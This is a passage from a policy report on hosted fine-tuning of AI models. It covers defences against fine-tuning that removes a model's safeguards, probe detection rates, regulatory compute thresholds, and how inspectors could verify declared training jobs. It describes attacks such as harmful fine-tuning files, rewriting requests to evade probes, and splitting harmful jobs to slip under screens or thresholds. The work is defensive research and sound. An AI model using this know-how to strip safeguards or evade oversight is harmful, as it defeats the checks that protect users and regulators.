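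The probe's threshold was chosen by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare and customers dislike interruptions. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99 percent of attacks in very long requests. This is a concern for a host that tests a probe only on short prompts but serves customers who send entire documents.

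The selected probe also missed 42 percent of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to evade detection, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods don't do much to stop attackers who adapt. Those attackers could change only the wording of a request, whereas a fine-tuning customer can also change the model that produces the activations. Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe against customers who were trying to evade it.

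## Can the developer train on customer data without losing the safeguards?

The developer can partly preserve the safeguards. In tests on small models, researchers have kept most of a model's safeguards intact even when a fifth of the training examples were harmful. They did this by changing how the training works, which only the party running it can do. Such changes limit how much a customer's file can alter the model, which a data screen or a model check does not do.

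The simplest limits are on training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Long training can wear down protections that survive a short job. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence for hosted services, reports that some earlier defences failed by the fifth pass, while its own held for 50. A host using one of the weaker defences could cap every job at three or four passes. Protections built into released weights, by contrast, have to survive whatever training later users choose. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues kept training open-weight models with six such protections, and all 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with.

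*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups the more elaborate defences by whether the developer applies them before, during or after fine-tuning.

### Preparing the model

Ordinary safety training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer can also use harmful requests to simulate an attack. In the Booster method, the developer makes a trial update towards harmful answers and measures how much the model learned from it, then adjusts the real weights so that such an update would teach the model less. The developer does this once, and every later fine-tuning job starts from the prepared model.

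The rehearsal covers only one training step, and real fine-tuning jobs run for many more. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, fine-tuned a model prepared with Booster on files in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of malicious requests after training on 500 examples, and to 44.5 percent after 2,500.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a longer rehearsal. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the change in the weights, *δ*. It then trains the original model to give safe answers both as it is and with *δ* added, by minimizing

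*αL*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* measures how badly the model predicts the safe answers, and *α* sets the balance. Reusing the same *δ* for many updates keeps the cost down. With one harmful dataset, this preparation cut the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning from 56.0 to 18.2 percent. With another, the rate fell only from 76.1 to 71.4 percent. A developer can't predict what customers will upload, so preparation alone is a weak safeguard.

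Booster barely changed the first of those rates (57.4 percent). These tests trained all the model's weights, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained an adapter. A host can choose to train adapters, but a defence that works with them may fail on a service that trains all the weights, as OpenAI's reportedly does.

Some published results do hold up when repeated. *TamperBench* (2026) checked its own software by repeating a test of T-Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training to make refusals more robust. When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the harmfulness rate was 7 percent, lower than the 15 percent in the original paper.

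### Adding examples and penalties

During fine-tuning, the host can mix its own examples into the customer's file. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. After training on subtly bad legal advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 25.3 percent of general questions. When the researchers mixed in 5 percent ordinary, helpful examples, chosen at random, the rate fell to 2.3 percent.

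A better choice of examples reduced it to 0.8 percent. The researchers picked answers that the original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, since learning those answers should pull a model away from misalignment. They left out refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent.

With the extra examples, the model still gave bad legal advice in 21.7 percent of its answers to legal questions, compared with 22.7 percent without them. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted the customer's training to take effect without spreading to other topics. A host that objected to the legal advice itself would still have to catch it in the data or the finished model.

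The host can also penalize the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Training then minimizes

*L*(task) + *λD*,

where *D* measures how much the model's predictions on the customer's data differ from the original model's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced misaligned answers after the legal training to 2.2 percent, but it can also block legitimate learning. Kaczér and colleagues made up an arithmetic task in which symbols such as "+" and "×" swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 30 to 38 percent on the harder levels, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0 or 1 percent. It had no such trouble learning to answer questions in Faroese. An insurer that uses common words in unusual senses might run into the same problem as the swapped symbols.

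*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that defences that fix the balance between safety and task performance in advance are vulnerable to deep fine-tuning. *Learning to Stay Safe* instead adjusts the strength of its constraint during training. In its experiment, five models were fine-tuned for 20 passes on 300 examples, all harmful. Ordinary training raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to over 96 percent. A fixed constraint gave partial protection, and the adaptive one kept the rate close to where it started.

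### Antibody

Nguyen and colleagues combine preparation with a change to the training itself. Their method, Antibody, makes the model learn less from examples it would normally refuse to answer.

The developer first prepares the model using about 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with both a refusal and a harmful answer. Let *H*(*θ*) measure how badly a model with weights *θ* predicts the harmful answers. The developer trains the model to refuse while also keeping

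*S*(*θ*) = *H*(*θ*) − min *H*(*θ*′)

small, where *θ*′ ranges over all weights within a short distance of *θ*. A small *S* means that no small change to the weights would make harmful answers much more likely, so a harmful example in a customer's file has little effect at first. This resembles Booster, except that the developer adjusts the strength of this term at every step.

Small effects can still add up over a long job. In the second stage, the host therefore gives each example a weight (not to be confused with the model's weights) that determines how much the model learns from it. Training works through the customer's file in small batches. For a request *x* with the customer's answer *y*, the host calculates

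*r* = *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(refusal | *x*),

the probability that the current model gives the customer's answer divided by the probability that it gives a stock refusal. In the form used in the main tests, the example's weight is its *r* divided by the sum of all the *r* values in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains three claims forms with *r* = 4 and one harmful example with *r* = 0.25. The harmful example gets a weight of 0.25/12.25, or about 2 percent, compared with 25 percent in ordinary training. The host recalculates the weights at every step, so as the model gets better at claims forms and their *r* values rise, the harmful example counts for even less.

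The weighting would fail if the harmful examples gradually taught the model to stop refusing, because their *r* values would then rise. To prevent this, the developer also simulates a harmful update during the first stage and trains the model to keep refusing after such an update.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main test, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 80 percent of them school maths problems and 20 percent harmful. They then sent each model 699 malicious requests and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, along with a second test on general instructions. Vaccine is the method T-Vaccine derives from, and Lisa alternates between the customer's examples and the host's safety examples.

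| Method | Harmful answers after maths | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers after general instructions | Answers preferred to a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 10.9% | 39.5% | 61.4% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 57.6% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | 24.2% | 58.1% |

On the maths data, Antibody reduced harmful answers from 14.5 to 0.6 percent on Qwen and from 32.1 to 0.9 percent on Gemma, and maths accuracy was slightly higher on both. When the researchers raised the share of harmful examples in the training file from zero to 25 percent, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.1 to 27.9 percent with ordinary training, but only from 1.0 to 1.3 percent with Antibody.

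The result for general instructions is much less reassuring. Almost a quarter of the answers were harmful, more than twice as many as with Lisa, and the model also did slightly worse on the customer's task. The longer training, 100 passes instead of 20, doesn't fully explain the difference, because harmful answers stayed below 10 percent after 100 passes on maths. The researchers ran the test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The result still matters because many honest customers upload varied instructions that look more like this file than like a set of maths problems.

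When the parts were added one at a time, the basic preparation cut Llama's harmful answers after maths training from 23.9 to 13.0 percent, the weighting cut them to 4.4 percent, and the refusal exercise cut them to 1.2 percent. Maths accuracy rose from 10.9 to 16.0 percent with the preparation, then fell to 13.8 percent when the weighting was added. The weighting therefore loses the customer some accuracy, although the full method still beats ordinary training on this task.

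The weighting rule also has gaps that these tests don't cover. Because the weights in a batch always add up to 1, a batch of only harmful examples would still produce a full update. The data screen would probably reject a file that harmful, but the tests included no file with more than 25 percent harmful examples. Insecure code is harder to deal with because a model has no reason to refuse an ordinary programming request, so the rule would probably give a flawed answer as much weight as a good one. The rule might also give too little weight to legitimate material that a model tends to refuse, such as violent text for training a content classifier.

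Nguyen and colleagues also tested harmful examples from a different source, and the model still gave them lower scores than the harmless ones. But they don't report a test against a customer who knew the weighting rule and chose data with it in mind. Results against customers who don't know the rule are best treated as an upper limit on how well the method would protect a commercial service.

Antibody also became much less effective when the learning rate was ten times higher than in the main tests. A host can forbid such high rates, though some customers may need them. Preparing the model took 5.8 hours on one processor, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training, but the developer does this only once per base model. Each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, or 77 percent longer, and the researchers list this added time among the method's limitations.

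### Freezing part of the model

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, WSR-Tune, that restricts which weights can change instead of which examples count. Refusals depend on many weights, so they are hard to protect by freezing only a few. The developer therefore rewrites each weight matrix in different coordinates before choosing what to freeze.

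It runs harmful requests and refusals through the model, records the activations that enter each matrix *W*, and finds the directions in which they vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix *U*, it calculates

*W̃* = *WU*.

*W̃* describes the same model, but the information relevant to refusals should now be concentrated in fewer numbers. The developer measures how strongly each number in *W̃* affects refusals and freezes the top 10 percent, so training on the customer's data can change only the rest.

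Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, including requests rewritten to get around its safeguards. WSR-Tune lowered the rate from 20.8 percent after ordinary training to 6.9 percent, but it also lowered maths accuracy from 41.2 to 39.0 percent. On the 13-billion-weight version, WSR-Tune improved both measures. On Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell only from 5.4 to 5.0 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come from freezing weights, since freezing important weights in the original coordinates brought the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat down to 9.2 percent.

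These figures don't show whether WSR-Tune is better than Antibody. The main tests used harmless customer data, so they measured protection against accidental damage, like the damage from training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. A host might want protection against both accidental and deliberate damage. Kim and colleagues found that WSR-Tune worked well alongside added safety examples, but they did not combine it with Antibody.

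Kim and colleagues' comparison also shows that some defences transfer poorly to new settings. SN-Tune, which freezes neurons that seem important for safety, raised compliance with harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B from 9.3 to 54.4 percent. Lisa lowered maths accuracy by 1.7 points in Nguyen and colleagues' test, but by 26.8 points in this comparison, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Kim and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have found the best settings for the others, but a host would face the same difficulty with each new base model.

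### Repairing the model afterwards

A host can also let training run normally and then repair the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* gives the example of Antidote, which removes the weights most responsible for harmful behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues describe Safe LoRA, which keeps only the part of an adapter that is compatible with the model's safety training. The host doesn't need to predict the customer's settings to make these repairs, and it can repeat the model check afterwards.

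It is hard to repair the safeguards without undoing the training the customer paid for. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a repair method called SafeDelta reduced compliance with harmful requests from 20.8 to 5.6 percent, but maths accuracy fell from 41.2 to 19.8 percent. Another method, Resta, reduced compliance only to 10.6 percent but kept accuracy at 36.9 percent. An insurer might find that its heavily repaired model classified claims badly and have no idea why.

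### From experiments to commercial services

The largest model tested has 9 billion weights in Antibody, 13 billion in WSR-Tune and 32 billion in Kaczér and colleagues' study. Frontier models are far larger and go through much more elaborate safety training. They may resist damage better, but emergent misalignment was stronger in larger models, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on its own models.

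Reinforcement fine-tuning has had less attention. Nguyen and colleagues leave it to future work. Kaczér and colleagues ran a small experiment on maths problems, which measured how well the model learned but not whether it stayed safe. Ordinary reinforcement training raised accuracy from 66 to 91 percent. Mixing in safety examples did not reduce that gain, but steering the model with a persona vector during training, one of their best defences for supervised fine-tuning, eliminated it.

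Kaczér and colleagues argue that providers could easily adopt their mixing method, which needs only about 5 percent more training data, but they don't name one that has. Nguyen and colleagues recommend Antibody to fine-tuning services but don't report that any service uses it. A host could be using such a method without its customers knowing.

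## How do laws and treaty proposals treat fine-tuning?

If the insurer fine-tunes a model on 500 claims forms today, neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier-AI laws of California and New York require anyone to report the job. Whether these laws cover a training job depends mainly on how much computing it uses, and ordinary fine-tuning uses very little. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, sets much lower limits, but the insurer's job would fall below those too.

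### The EU's one-third criterion

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and brings it to the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) pose systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

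Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act leaves open who is responsible for a model once somebody fine-tunes it. The European Commission tries to settle this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

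Customers of closed models often don't know how much computing was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

A customer who became the provider of a modified model would have to document only the modification, including any new training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way to spare businesses unnecessary work. But according to the guidelines, a customer who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

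All this assumes that the customer modifies the model, which is doubtful when the developer runs the training. A footnote in the guidelines leaves the question to case-by-case assessment and adds that control over the weights may be an important factor, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API." According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has since given similar answers, under which duties may shift with the degree of modification and with operational control.

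Under that test, OpenAI would probably count as the modifier of the insurer's model, because the insurer never holds the weights. The guidelines treat any further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI would then have to keep its documentation up to date and continue assessing systemic risk, if the base model poses any. It would not have to send the AI Office an entry for each customer's fine-tuning job.

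The rules could apply differently to the same job on Azure, where Microsoft controls the weights but OpenAI is the original provider. Microsoft might therefore count as a downstream modifier, but it would have no obligations for the modification because the job uses far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The insurer would have no obligations as a model provider in either case.

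The compliance deadline further weakens the developer's duties. For models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and plans to remove it from its API in January 2027, more than six months before that deadline.

The Commission defends the one-third criterion by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the model's risks. That is plausible, but small modifications can also change those risks, as Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking."

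*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. This suits hosted services better than a compute criterion, because the host can put the same questions to the model before and after training. But somebody would have to test every fine-tuning job just to find out whether the law applied to it.

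### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies later. A company that trains such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

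The insurer is not a developer under SB 53, since it would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself to count as one. OpenAI's position is less certain, because when it finishes the insurer's model and starts serving it, it is arguably making a modified version available to a third party. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", and OpenAI could reasonably argue that training on 500 claims forms isn't a substantial change. That argument would be harder to make for a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, but OpenAI would first have to notice the change.

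SB 53 may not cover the models that customers can fine-tune. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.1, and a small model like Claude 3 Haiku is very probably below the law's compute threshold. The law requires developers to report unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or injury. A fine-tuning job that a customer orders is not unauthorized in the ordinary sense.

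New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from them, meaning trained to imitate their answers, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Neither the June version nor California's approach covers the insurer. Even the $5 million threshold is about 40,000 times the average cost of the hosted jobs in Egler and colleagues' audit study, which was $120. OpenAI has safety duties under the act as a frontier developer, but they apply to its models, not to each customer's job.

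### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft agreement by researchers at MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits AI training worldwide. The researchers believe superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, so they want states to stop well short of it and to verify that others have stopped too.

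The draft treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and it lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. It defines post-training as any run after a model's first large one, and includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty. Every hosted fine-tuning job on GPT-4.1 would therefore count as post-training.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, states would have to prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and any post-training run above 10^23. The lower limit for post-training is meant to restrict changes to existing models that were trained with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, many with published weights. They accept that states can't stop people from using those weights, but think states can prevent large modifications.

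A run above 10^22 but below the relevant ban would need approval. The duty to report it falls on the state where it takes place, not directly on the developer or the customer. Before the run starts, the state would have to give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, and an estimate of how much computing the run will use. If the insurer somehow ordered a hosted job of this size from OpenAI, the US government would have to report it, and the technical body's staff would get supervised access to the insurer's claims data. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, partly because such data may include health records or trade secrets. Refusing access would be a ground for denying the run.

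The job would also need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the data center, who would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the final model, and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. This is far more access than any of the laws above would give a regulator. Staff could also read the data before training, which would solve the problem of the deleted data file.

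Article IV lets companies carry out runs below 10^22 operations "without oversight or approval" from the technical body. A hosted service would still be under some supervision, because the treaty requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) to be housed in a declared facility. Inspectors would monitor the chips there to rule out prohibited training. They might therefore know that OpenAI was running a fine-tuning service there but have no right to see what was in the insurer's file.

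The thresholds are low compared with those in existing law. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation contrasted them with the EU's 10^25 operations and California's 10^26, and predicted political resistance. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety. Its researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, while a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance. They chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident.

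### How small an ordinary job is

A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

*C* = 6*NT*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *T* the number of tokens processed. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes

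6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations.

A job of 10 million tokens is already generous. If each of the insurer's 500 forms takes up 1,000 tokens with its correct entries, the whole file is 500,000 tokens, and the job goes through it 20 times. Training an adapter needs only about two-thirds as much computing as full fine-tuning, because the service doesn't have to calculate changes to the base model's weights.

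The treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 operations is about 1,700 times the compute used in the example job. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach that threshold. At the same speed, the chips would finish the example job in a little over six minutes. A customer using the same model would need about 17 billion tokens to reach the threshold, or 17 million different claims forms if the service trained on each form once.

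Reinforcement fine-tuning uses more computing because the model has to write its own answers, but an ordinary job is still far below the threshold. In the OpenAI log described earlier, one step has about 500 training answers, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning each. If all 20 steps were alike, the model would write about 33 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion weights, writing those tokens and training on them would take roughly 2.7 × 10^19 operations, about 1/375 of the threshold.

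The table compares the supervised version of the example job with each rule. The EU figure assumes that the base model has systemic risk and that the customer can't learn or estimate its training compute. The two state laws count all the training behind a model, so a customer would have to do that much training itself to become a developer.

| Rule | Line, in operations | Line divided by the example job | Duty on the hosted customer | Duty on the developer |
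|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 560,000 | None as a model provider | Keep the base model's documentation current, if the developer counts as the modifier |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | about 17 million | None | A public report, if the new version is "substantially modified" |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | about 17 million | None | General safety duties, with no report on the job |
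| Draft treaty, reporting | 10^22 | about 1,700 | None | None |
| Draft treaty, ban on post-training | 10^23 | about 17,000 | None | None |

The draft treaty's definitions also don't add successive runs together, so a customer could exceed 10^22 operations in total through 2,000 jobs, each starting from the model the previous one produced, without any single job being reportable. Negotiators could fix this by counting all the training a model has had since its first large run, much as California adds fine-tuning compute to the original total.

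Lowering the limit enough to catch single jobs would be much harder. A limit of 6 × 10^18 operations would cover any job that runs a single H100 for about an hour and 40 minutes, including much student and hobby work on small models. Another reader of MIRI's explanation thought even a limit of 10^20 would be very impractical to enforce, and the example job would fall below that limit too. Most of the jobs caught would be harmless, because the number of operations measures how much training took place, not what the model learned. Training on a file of refusals takes as much computing as training on a file of harmful answers of the same length.

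All of this fits MIRI's aim of stopping anyone from training a superintelligence, since an insurer's claims model doesn't bring one closer. Its researchers do warn that new methods that make much better use of fine-tuning are a major risk to the agreement, and they propose restrictions on research partly for that reason. MIRI's *Summary* outlines a path to adoption in which the United States and China likewise give each other advance notice of major training runs before they negotiate limits on training. But a regulator who wants to know whether somebody has removed a model's safeguards needs a rule that doesn't depend on the size of the training run.

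### A rule about where training happens

A hosted-only rule would require everyone who customizes a frontier model to do so through a declared service, even for small jobs. No published law, bill or treaty draft appears to contain such a rule. Shevlane wanted developers to vet modifications, and Kembery and colleagues recommended that organizations consider fine-tuning interfaces, but neither proposed making hosted services the only legal way to customize a model.

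The closest precedent for a hosted-only rule is in the draft treaty's rules on chips. Owners of clusters above the 16-chip limit may have to move them into a larger declared facility and would then use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome because companies already rent computing in the cloud. A hosted-only rule would apply the same idea to weights. Customers could still use the model, but its weights would stay where an inspector can find them.

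At a minimum, the rule would need to cover the following points. The wording is only illustrative.

1. A covered model is any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any model that somebody makes by training it further.
2. Nobody may train the weights of a covered model, or added weights for use with it, except on a service whose operator has declared it to the authority.
3. Nobody may give the weights of a covered model to anyone who does not operate a declared service.
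4. These duties apply to jobs of any size, including jobs under private contracts and the developer's own post-training.
5. The operator that runs a job must declare it, even if a check later blocks the result. The declaration must identify the customer and give the settings, the results and version of each check, and hashes of the base model, the data, any grader and every saved checkpoint.
6. The operator must keep the data, the grader and the weights for a fixed period and let the authority examine them.

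Point 1 still uses a compute threshold borrowed from the AI Act, but applies it to the model instead of the fine-tuning job. Once GPT-6.2 is covered, any training on it must be declared, whether it uses 500 forms or 17 billion tokens. The threshold would probably leave out Claude 3 Haiku. A regulator might accept that for a small model from 2024, but as training methods improve, models below the threshold will become more capable and the authority would have to lower it.

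Point 2 mentions added weights because a company that trained only an adapter could claim that it had not changed the model. The rule doesn't cover prompts because they don't train any weights. The draft treaty also excludes prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models.

Point 3 is the most drastic because it would prohibit developers from publishing the weights of covered models. Without this ban, a customer could download a model and train it anywhere, which would make point 2 nearly impossible to enforce. Microsoft and AWS could still host other companies' models, as long as they declared their services.

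Point 5 places the duty to declare on whoever runs the training. This settles who must declare jobs on Azure and Bedrock, where the original developer may have no records. An authority would still need a way to check that the list of jobs was complete and the hashes were genuine.

Developers would probably object most to declaring their own post-training under point 4. They run many internal experiments, and a full declaration for each would be a burden and might reveal trade secrets. But if the rule exempted internal work, a developer could describe a model it had customized for a bank as an internal project. One compromise would be to accept a brief declaration for each internal experiment and require a full one before anyone outside the team that trained the model could use it.

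## Could an outside inspector verify what a service has trained?

An outside inspector could probably confirm that a hosted fine-tuning job ran as the developer declared it, because most such jobs are small enough to repeat. Confirming that the developer declared every job is much harder, because it has the weights and thousands of chips, and can fine-tune a model without using the service it offers customers.

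### Correctness, completeness and safety

Suppose OpenAI declares that it trained the insurer's model on a file of 500 claims forms. The declaration is correct if that file and the stated settings produced the model's weights. OpenAI's declarations as a whole are complete if it trained nothing else that it should have declared. Correct and complete declarations don't establish that the training was safe, since OpenAI could truthfully declare every detail of a harmful job.

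*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the problem into four claims. Two concern declared work, namely that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that they have the required properties. The other two are that known data centers did no undeclared work and that nobody has hidden data centers. A cheat would target whichever claim was easiest to fake, so a verification regime is only as reliable as the weakest of its four checks.

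OpenAI's own logs are mainly relevant to correctness. They list the data file, the settings and the resulting model, but an inspector has to trust that the entries are true. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that an auditor can't be sure a set of weights came from a given set of inputs, and that laws requiring documentation, such as the AI Act, rely on providers to report truthfully.

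An inspector could learn very little from the logs about whether they cover all training. If OpenAI numbered its jobs consecutively, a gap would reveal a deleted record, but an engineer who trained a model outside the service would leave no gap. The logs are also only as informative about safety as the checks behind them. A "pass" from an audit that misses almost half of harmful jobs is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

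### A sample declaration

The table shows what a declaration might contain for the insurer's June job, which trained the March claims model further on letters to policyholders. The entries are invented, and the computing figures assume a model with 100 billion weights.

| Field | Entry for the June job | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Verified business, insurance; name held under a code | Connect the customer's jobs and judge whether the data suit the business |
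| Base model | Hash of the March model's weights | Confirm where training started |
| Ancestry | GPT-4.1, then the March job, then this one | Find every earlier data file |
| Data | Hash of 800 letters; hash of the 12 examples OpenAI dropped | Confirm that a file is the one used |
| Source of the answers | Staff, with drafts from a named larger model | Look for traits passed on from that model |
| Method and settings | Supervised, all weights, three passes, seed, version of the training code | Repeat the job |
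| Computing | 7 × 10^17 operations; 7 × 10^18 with the March job | Add up a series of small jobs |
| Results | Hashes of three checkpoints, with the one in use marked | Compare them with the model that answers customers |
| Checks | Version and scores of each check; one earlier attempt blocked | Repeat the checks and examine the blocked attempt |

The hash of the data should include a secret random number. Without it, somebody who knew most of a short file could guess the rest by hashing possible versions until one matched.

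Each record should also contain the hash of the record before it. If *r*₁ is the hash of the March record, the June record's hash is

*r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁, *D*, *S*, *W*),

where *H* is the hash function and *D*, *S* and *W* are the hashes of the June data, settings and weights. Any later change to the March record would change *r*₁, and *r*₂ would no longer match. OpenAI would have to send each hash to the authority as soon as the job ended, because otherwise it could rewrite the whole series later.

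Ancestry matters because a customer can divide a harmful job into harmless-looking ones. If a data screen allows five flagged examples per file, ten jobs in a row could put 50 of them into one model. If inspectors discover in September that the March model was harmful, they can also use ancestry to find every model built on it.

### Repeating the training

An inspector can test a declaration by repeating the training with the declared data, settings and base model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method for large training runs that needs less computation, called proof of training data.

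The host first commits itself to a data file. It hashes each example and combines the hashes into a seed,

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*dₙ*), *r*),

where *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the examples and *r* is a number the host chooses. The seed fixes the order in which the examples enter training. Changing one character in one example produces a completely different order, so the host can't train on one file and later find another that fits the same history.

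During training, the host saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It then gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier starts with a test that uses a peculiarity of training: a model predicts examples unusually well just after learning from them. For a sample of examples *d*, the verifier calculates

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on examples held out of training) − (loss on *d*),

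where loss measures how badly a checkpoint *W* predicts a text. *M* should jump at the checkpoint right after the host says it used *d*. If it doesn't, the host may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data.

The verifier also looks for intervals in which the weights moved unusually far, and trains again over those intervals. Two honest runs differ slightly because of noise in the hardware. If *W* is the starting checkpoint, *W*′ the one the host reported and *Ŵ* the one the verifier obtained, the verifier accepts the interval when

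2‖*Ŵ* − *W*′‖ / (‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ + ‖*W*′ − *W*‖)

is below some tolerance. Dividing by the distance travelled is important for fine-tuning, because a short job barely moves the weights and even a false result would be close to the true one.

Choi and Shavit's team tested these checks mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. Checking 1 percent of the examples took 1.3 percent of the computing used for training, not counting any intervals the verifier repeated. When the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of the data in one interval, the memorization test missed it because a verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. But the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, and repeating the interval confirmed the discrepancy. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few intervals could go undetected, and that their method can't yet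 detect a hidden trigger planted in a model.

The method does not fit hosted fine-tuning well. It needs at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, but OpenAI saves one per pass and keeps only the last three. A job can have as few as 10 examples, which can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to search for a convenient one. The memorization test may need adjusting for jobs that make many passes over little data. The method does not cover reinforcement fine-tuning, because nobody knows the model's training answers in advance.

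But the small size of the jobs also makes most of this unnecessary, because an inspector could repeat them. Choi and colleagues rejected repeating whole training runs because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Repeating the 10-million-token job described earlier would take one H100 chip an hour and 40 minutes.

Repeating a random sample of whole jobs would detect a host that often files false declarations. A sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of catching a host that falsifies one declaration in a thousand. Repeating those jobs would cost $384,000 at $120 each, the average price in Egler and colleagues' audit study. If a service with 100,000 jobs falsified only one declaration, the same sample would have a 3.2 percent chance of including that job.

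The inspector needs hardware similar to the host's, or the differences between chips may look like cheating. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), from cleverhans, describes setting the tolerance at about a hundredth of the average difference between two models trained independently on the same data. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh try to control this hardware noise in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They intend their method for services that train models for clients who lack the computing power, which is close to hosted fine-tuning.

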